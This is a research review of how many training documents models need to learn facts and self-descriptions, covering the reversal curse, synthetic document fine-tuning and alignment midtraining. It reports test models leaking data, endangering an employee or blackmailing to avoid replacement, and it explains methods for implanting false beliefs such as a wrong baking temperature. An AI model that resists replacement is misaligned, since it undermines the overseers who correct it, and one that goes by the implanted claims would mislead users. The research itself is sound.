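Neither size nor repetition improved models' ability to reverse a fact, such as naming a person from a description when training always put the name first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote some facts with the name first and others with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always in the same order.

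| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, but the smaller GPT-3 models and a LLaMA-1 model with 7 billion parameters did no better when tested in the reverse order. A model trained only on sentences that put the name first gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when asked who directed the film. Expanding the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 documents didn't help, and neither did adding other facts stated in both orders. The models could easily make the same inference when the fact was in the prompt.

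The order of the question and answer in a training instruction can also determine whether a model follows it. In another experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on 1,100 instructions about how to answer particular questions. Most of the instructions came with a matching example, and the training made 20 passes over the data. The models followed more than 80% of the instructions without examples when the question came first, but fewer than 7% when the answer came first, as in "Answer with *Charlotte's Web* when you see this question". All three sizes showed the same pattern.

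When a model seems to need more exposures to a fact, it may instead need documents that present the fact in a different order. If every document about the Kelvane seed bank names Ilse Maarten before mentioning what she founded, a model may learn to say what she founded but not who founded the seed bank. A few documents in the reverse order could help where a hundred more in the original order might not. Paraphrases won't solve the problem unless they also change the order.

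Training on large amounts of ordinary text doesn't completely solve the problem either. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, it was right 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. Grosse's influence estimates also fell to almost zero when the key phrases in a training text came in the opposite order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare. They reduced it by also training models on reversed text, with names and other chosen phrases kept intact.

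The training objective matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text, and 0% for Llama. Changing Llama's fine-tuning method raised its score by about 70 points. So language models can learn to do reversal tasks with suitable training, but making an ordinary next-word predictor larger doesn't remove the reversal curse.

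### How related facts and written-out inferences help

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found two qualifications. They first confirmed the basic result with a more recent model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. After fine-tuning on the celebrity facts in one order, the model scored close to zero when tested in the reverse order. When the whole training set was in the prompt instead, it made almost no mistakes.

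The model did better with facts that belonged to a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so the model couldn't rely on its earlier training. They wrote 2,200 short documents about this invented world and trained the model on them. It then reversed some facts with better than chance accuracy. Related facts may have helped. For instance, a model that has learned that birds include eagles may be more likely to classify an eagle as a bird if it has also learned that eagles have wings.

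The researchers also overcame most of the problem by having a language model reword and reverse each training sentence and write out conclusions that followed from combining documents. Fine-tuning on this extra text raised performance on reversed facts to about the level the model reached with the documents in its prompt, and sometimes higher. The model still struggled when the only fact in training about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

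Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, so their results can't show how size affects the need for such text. But their method suggests why a developer might need fewer original documents with a more capable model. A model that reasons well about documents in its prompt can turn each one into several useful exposures, which cover conclusions it wouldn't draw from training on the original alone.

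### More recent models

Few experiments vary both model size and the number of exposures to a description. Most of the experiments published since 2025 use one or two models, so they provide limited evidence about whether the pattern from GPT-3 still holds.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reused Pangolin and Albatross and added Axolotl, a chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot. Then they showed the models examples of a chatbot's replies, presented as the models' own, and asked the models to name themselves and describe their behaviour. GPT-4o often named Pangolin after examples in German, but it couldn't reliably identify the other two. GPT-4o mini, presumably the smaller model, struggled with all three. Both were better at describing the behaviour, but they could do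 that from the examples in the prompt.

This result agrees with the earlier trend, but it comes from only one of three chatbots. GPT-4o became less likely to name Axolotl after seeing examples in which most words began with vowels. The difference between the Pangolin and Axolotl results suggests that a familiar behaviour is easier to connect to its description than an unusual one.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer a possible reason why familiar behaviours are easier. They studied the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on several tasks, including Treutlein's cities and functions. When fine-tuning succeeded, the model had mostly learned to add a single fixed direction to its internal values, which pushed it towards a concept it already had. A model trained on distances to Paris under a code name may therefore only need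 to link the code name to what it has already learned about the city.

On this account, a larger model might need fewer exposures because it has already formed more of the relevant concepts. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues didn't compare model sizes or test the chatbot descriptions. Their results also show that the training method can easily hide an ability. When they adjusted all of Gemma's layers, it learned the training data for the city and function tasks but almost completely failed to draw the wider conclusions, though it often succeeded when they adjusted only one well-chosen layer. If a comparison of model sizes used only one method, the effects of a poor choice of method could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

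### Descriptions followed by practice

A description that a model doesn't act on straight away can still affect how quickly the model learns from later practice. Berglund and colleagues showed this with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. After training it on the chatbot descriptions, they used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model wrote film reviews as Pangolin and earned up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German. The prompts were in English and never mentioned German.

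A model trained on Pangolin's description wrote 88% of its reviews in German after 500 updates. A model trained without that description never discovered the bonus for German. The smaller model's weakness at acting on descriptions therefore mattered less once it was trained with rewards, because it only had to write in German occasionally for the reward to reinforce it.

Imran and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it in stages on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. The version already trained on Axolotl's description adopted the style more fully than one that hadn't been.

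Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, measured how many examples a description can replace. They trained models on the code for short arithmetic functions and tested whether the models could work out what each function returns without the code in the prompt. The models could do this only if they had also trained on other functions with both code and worked examples. After that training, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters learned about as much from the code for a new function as from 100 worked examples of it.

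This doesn't mean one exposure was enough, because a model can train on the same piece of code many times. Cook and colleagues also report that performance improved with model size and the amount of training data. But as in the chatbot experiment, the models were still less reliable than when they had the instructions in the prompt.

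## How much text is used to teach large models a description of themselves?

In recent experiments, researchers have used about 40 million to 340 million tokens to teach large models how they, or AI systems in general, should behave. Researchers have rarely tried less, and none of these experiments shows how the amount needed changes with model size. A large model probably doesn't need that many different documents to learn what a description says, but it does seem to need documents about many kinds of situations to apply the description in new ones.

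Developers write descriptions of their own models, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values, and how Anthropic then confirmed that it had used the document in training. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is more than 35,000 tokens long. The recitation suggests that the training text included the document's own wording, but we can't tell from it how many times.

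### Amounts in recent experiments

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on machine-written documents that discuss a spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tuned them on conversations that follow the spec. In the main test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. After both stages, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 5% of the time, down from 68%, and Qwen3-32B did so 7% of the time, down from 54%. After training on the conversations alone, even when these included written-out reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14%.

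Li and colleagues fixed the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed only about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a similar result. This experiment measures how many conversations the documents can replace, not how many documents the model needs. The total amount of text may not have fallen. If a conversation averages 500 tokens (an assumed figure), 80,000 of them contain 40 million tokens, about as much as the documents.

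Researchers have also midtrained Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, on text about Anthropic's constitution. They extracted 40 values from the constitution, sorted them into four groups and aimed for 63,000 documents per group. To vary the documents, they combined document types, kinds of AI system, subject areas and framings in 630 ways, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 documents for each combination.

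The resulting corpus contains 394 million tokens in two versions of the same documents, one with a passage of explicit reasoning in each document and one without. Each model trained on only one version. The expansion ratio is each amount divided by the length of the constitution.

| Text | Tokens | Tokens per token of the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 394 million | about 11,300 |
| Version with reasoning passages | 258 million | about 7,400 |
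| Version without them | 137 million | about 3,900 |

An expansion ratio doesn't count exposures, because a document about an AI system in a hospital may express one value once and otherwise describe the hospital. If the researchers reached their target of 252,000 documents and each covered one value, the average value had about 6,300 exposures in one pass.

The models trained on this corpus blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a control model midtrained only on general text. The difference lasted through instruction tuning and further fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The researchers didn't try a smaller corpus or another model size.

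Google DeepMind used a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model of unpublished size. Its researchers turned a list of traits into Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a Gemini that has those traits. They did not report how many documents or tokens they used. Midtraining on these documents improved most of the safety scores, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning on conversations, though the researchers got this result only after weeks of failed attempts.

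Most of the changes that Google DeepMind credits for the eventual success concern the quality of the text, and using more text isn't one of them. The researchers planned what each document should show and why, had a model criticise and rewrite the drafts, and used a fuller description that explained how to trade one trait off against another. They also started from a model that had not yet had assistant training. They didn't test these changes separately, so any of them could be unnecessary.

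A very large set of documents can also have little effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), a model about as large as o4-mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, trained on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens. The documents were news articles, film plots, textbook chapters and other texts about AI systems that choose the right action, and they didn't describe the model itself. The training improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. But after training in mathematics and coding, the model did no better on realistic agent tasks than one that hadn't trained on the documents.

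OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may be too few. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues got large effects with an eighth as much text. They trained their model on documents discussing the spec it was meant to follow, then on conversations demonstrating the behaviour. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The two experiments also used different models and tests, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

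### What happens with less text?

In one crude comparison, removing the reasoning passages from the constitutional corpus cut the text by nearly half and mostly made no lasting difference to the results. But the number of documents stayed the same, so the models had just as many exposures to each value.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the source of OpenAI's documents, tracked the effect of such documents during midtraining. The rate at which the models chose misaligned actions typically reached its final level early, so the later documents may have added little. But one model's misalignment rate fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though documents about misbehaving AI systems made up the same share of its text as they had throughout pretraining. Something other than the share of these documents must therefore affect the rate, and it could also affect when the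 rate levels off.

More detailed evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, which implants a chosen, often false, claim in a model by training it on many documents written as if the claim were true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues published a recipe for this in April 2025, and later researchers have built on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, mostly used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one case they implanted the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

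Their standard set for one claim was 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, plus an equal number of ordinary web documents. Minder, Dumas and colleagues used the same amount in October 2025 to study the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves inside a model.

Slocum and colleagues compared sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The model usually began to answer in line with a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, it gave the implanted answer to most direct questions about the more plausible claims. Further documents still helped with claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and on a harder test that confronted the model with detailed technical accounts.

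The large model needed thousands of exposures to the more plausible claims, but many of these could come from repeated documents. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed and replaced the 40,000 documents with fewer documents repeated more often. The smaller sets worked just as well for these claims. Repetition didn't work as well for implausible claims. Belief in one such claim fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 documents about 20 times each.

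Depending on a training setting, a model can need several times as many exposures as another of the same size. Slocum and colleagues used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. When they made this set as small as possible, one pass over the 40,000 documents worked much less well than the usual method, but ten passes worked about as well.

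At about 6,300 documents per value, the constitutional corpus falls in the range where training begins to implant false claims. Values such as honesty should be easier to teach than false claims, because they contradict less of what a model has already learned. The probability that a model gave to a false claim before training predicted fairly well whether Slocum and colleagues could implant it. But a model has to act on a value, which was harder than recalling a fact in earlier experiments. Google DeepMind saw the same gap in Gemini 3 Flash. The first midtrained versions could list more of the intended traits, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

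### Many documents or many situations?

A large set of documents may be useful mainly because it covers many situations. Slocum and colleagues tested this by varying how many different prompts they used to generate 40,000 documents. At one extreme, all 40,000 paraphrased a single description of the claim.

The paraphrases worked about as well as more diverse documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly. But diverse documents worked much better when the model had to use the claim without a reminder, such as when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. So a model with 70 billion parameters still benefits from something like the auxiliary views discussed earlier, although this experiment can't show whether a smaller model benefits more.

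In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) reported another sign that breadth matters. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. Each training document followed a tag containing the claim it was about, and the test used claims that hadn't appeared in training.

The model was first trained on 40 claims, with varying numbers of documents about each one. The table gives the share of responses in which the model acted on a new claim without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt.

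| Documents per training claim | Acted on a new claim |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 8% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 500 | 32% |

The paper's text gives 8% as the score for one document, but its table lists that as the untrained model's score. Increasing the number of documents from 100 to 500 raised the score by only 4 points.

Adding more claims helped much more. With 100 documents per claim, the model acted on 65% of new claims after training on 100 claims, and on 86% after training on 10,000. The run with 100 claims scored about twice as high as the run with 40 claims and 500 documents each, even though it used half as many documents (10,000 instead of 20,000). The test claims differed between these two runs, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

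Sutradhar and Roger kept between 200 and 500 documents per claim for their main model, which trained on about 1,000 claims. For comparison, they implanted 25 other claims in the usual way, training a separate model on 10,000 documents for each. The results don't show that 500 documents can replace 10,000, because the main model is given the claim in its prompt during the test and doesn't have to store it in its weights. Its training documents teach it to treat tagged claims as true in general. The models trained on 10,000 documents about one claim were also more likely to keep asserting it when a user insisted that they were wrong.

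Similarly, a model that has learned to act on many descriptions of itself might act on a new one after fewer exposures. If so, a developer would do better to describe more traits than to write thousands of extra documents about each one. None of these studies tested this idea.

Li's comparison of three specs supports breadth more directly, because the amount of text was the same for each. All three contained the same five rules, but one stated only the rules, another also explained the reasons for them, and the third divided them into detailed subrules. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules, and 2% with the explanations.

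Using many kinds of document hasn't reliably made a description hold under pressure, however. Right after midtraining, the 120-billion-parameter models trained on the constitutional corpus were better than the control at resisting pressure over two turns of conversation and at resolving conflicts between values. Both advantages disappeared after instruction tuning, even though the corpus had 630 kinds of document. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned a value of compassion from synthetic documents, also lost its advantage after instruction tuning on 5,000 samples.

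The 120-billion-parameter models kept their lower rate of blackmail after later training. We can't tell from either experiment whether a larger or more varied set of documents would have preserved the gains that were lost.

False claims have held up better. Slocum's 70-billion-parameter model mostly continued to assert the false claims it was trained on through several rounds of argument with another model, except for the least plausible ones. But the researchers tested it without any later training, and defending a false claim about baking temperature is different from adhering to a value when it conflicts with a user's request or a goal.

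### Larger models with the same text

Slocum and colleagues ran the widest comparison of model sizes, implanting six false claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. Belief barely changed with size on open-ended questions, because most models scored close to the maximum, but it rose with size on two harder tests.

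It also rose with size in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, whose parameter counts are unpublished. These models were trained on conversations about the claims because OpenAI offered no way to fine-tune them on plain documents.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from small amounts of fine-tuning data. Their comparison of model sizes is consistent with this but doesn't test it, because they didn't also vary the number of documents. If a 1-billion-parameter model and a 72-billion-parameter model both score 95% after 40,000 documents (invented scores), the larger one might have reached that score after 1,000 documents or after 30,000. They had also developed their method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored highest, so the documents may suit that model unusually well.

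The other studies provide even less evidence about the effect of size. Li and colleagues used models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but for different tasks. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer some cheeses to others, and it then favoured either affordable products or pro-American positions, depending on which spec its midtraining documents had discussed. They used the larger models for the test about replacement, and those models had been through assistant training before they were trained on the documents.

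Larger models could need more text for some purposes. Sutradhar and Roger also trained Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on about 90% of new claims after training on 1,000 claims. But it did so without mentioning the prompt far less often than the 8-billion-parameter model did, at most 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that a more capable model may hold its existing beliefs more firmly and be more likely to notice a conflict. The two models come from different generations of the Qwen family, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

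A model that has learned a lot about AI training might also recognise synthetic documents as an attempt to change it. Slocum and colleagues report that their method still works when models know about the technique. But they tested it with false claims, and a model may have more reason to suspect documents about its own character.

### Is the usual amount a habit?

The amounts used are partly a matter of convenience. Synthetic documents are cheap, so researchers have little reason to look for the minimum needed. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 20 million tokens with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimate that a cheaper model would have cost $16. At Haiku's price, the 258 million tokens of constitutional text would cost about $1,000, although the researchers used a more expensive model. Researchers also reuse earlier methods. The synthetic document studies adapted Wang's method, and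 Google DeepMind adapted Li's.

Extra text can have side effects, though. After training on 40,000 documents about one claim, Slocum's model sometimes brought up the subject in conversations that had little to do with it. Using 8,000 documents greatly reduced the problem but weakened the belief. Adding ordinary web text and putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document reduced the problem and mostly preserved the belief.

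When the text describes a character, the corresponding problem is that the model may learn to show a trait everywhere, even where it doesn't fit. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a model on conversations in which it asked for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Midtraining documents can cause the same problem if nearly all of them show situations that call for the trait. Adding more documents doesn't fix this if the model writing them keeps producing the same pattern.

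The evidence suggests that the variety of documents matters more than their number. Slocum's 70-billion-parameter model learned plausible claims from a small collection repeated many times, but used them much better in new situations when the documents were diverse. A few thousand documents covering hundreds of situations might therefore teach a large model as much as a few hundred thousand. This is a guess for self-descriptions, because the experiment with repeated documents tested isolated claims. Some descriptions may also resemble the implausible claims, which did need more distinct documents. For instance, a spec might describe a model as calmly accepting its own replacement, when much of the model's training text shows AI systems resisting replacement.

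### What researchers haven't measured

The main missing evidence is a measurement of how a model's behaviour changes with the number of documents describing it. Researchers could train several sizes of one model family on 50, 500 and 5,000 documents per trait. They would need to vary the number of documents, the number of situations covered and the number of passes over the text separately, because most existing comparisons change at least two of these together. They would also need to tune the learning rate for each model size.

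None of the self-description studies reports a comparison between training on rewritten versions of the spec and repeating the spec itself for the same number of tokens, so they don't show how much the rewriting adds. Rephrasing helped Kimi K2 only modestly with ordinary facts, but Berglund's largest GPT-3 model barely acted on descriptions without rephrasing. A current frontier model might need only 30 rewordings of a description, or it might need descriptions of many more situations.

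The tests should measure recall, behaviour in new situations and behaviour under pressure, both right after midtraining and after the full assistant training. The number of documents needed could differ between these measures. A 120-billion-parameter model might be able to list a spec's values after 50 documents about each, but need 5,000 about each to keep to them when a user pushes back. Developers would then still need large document sets for the largest models, even though those models learn the facts from far fewer documents.
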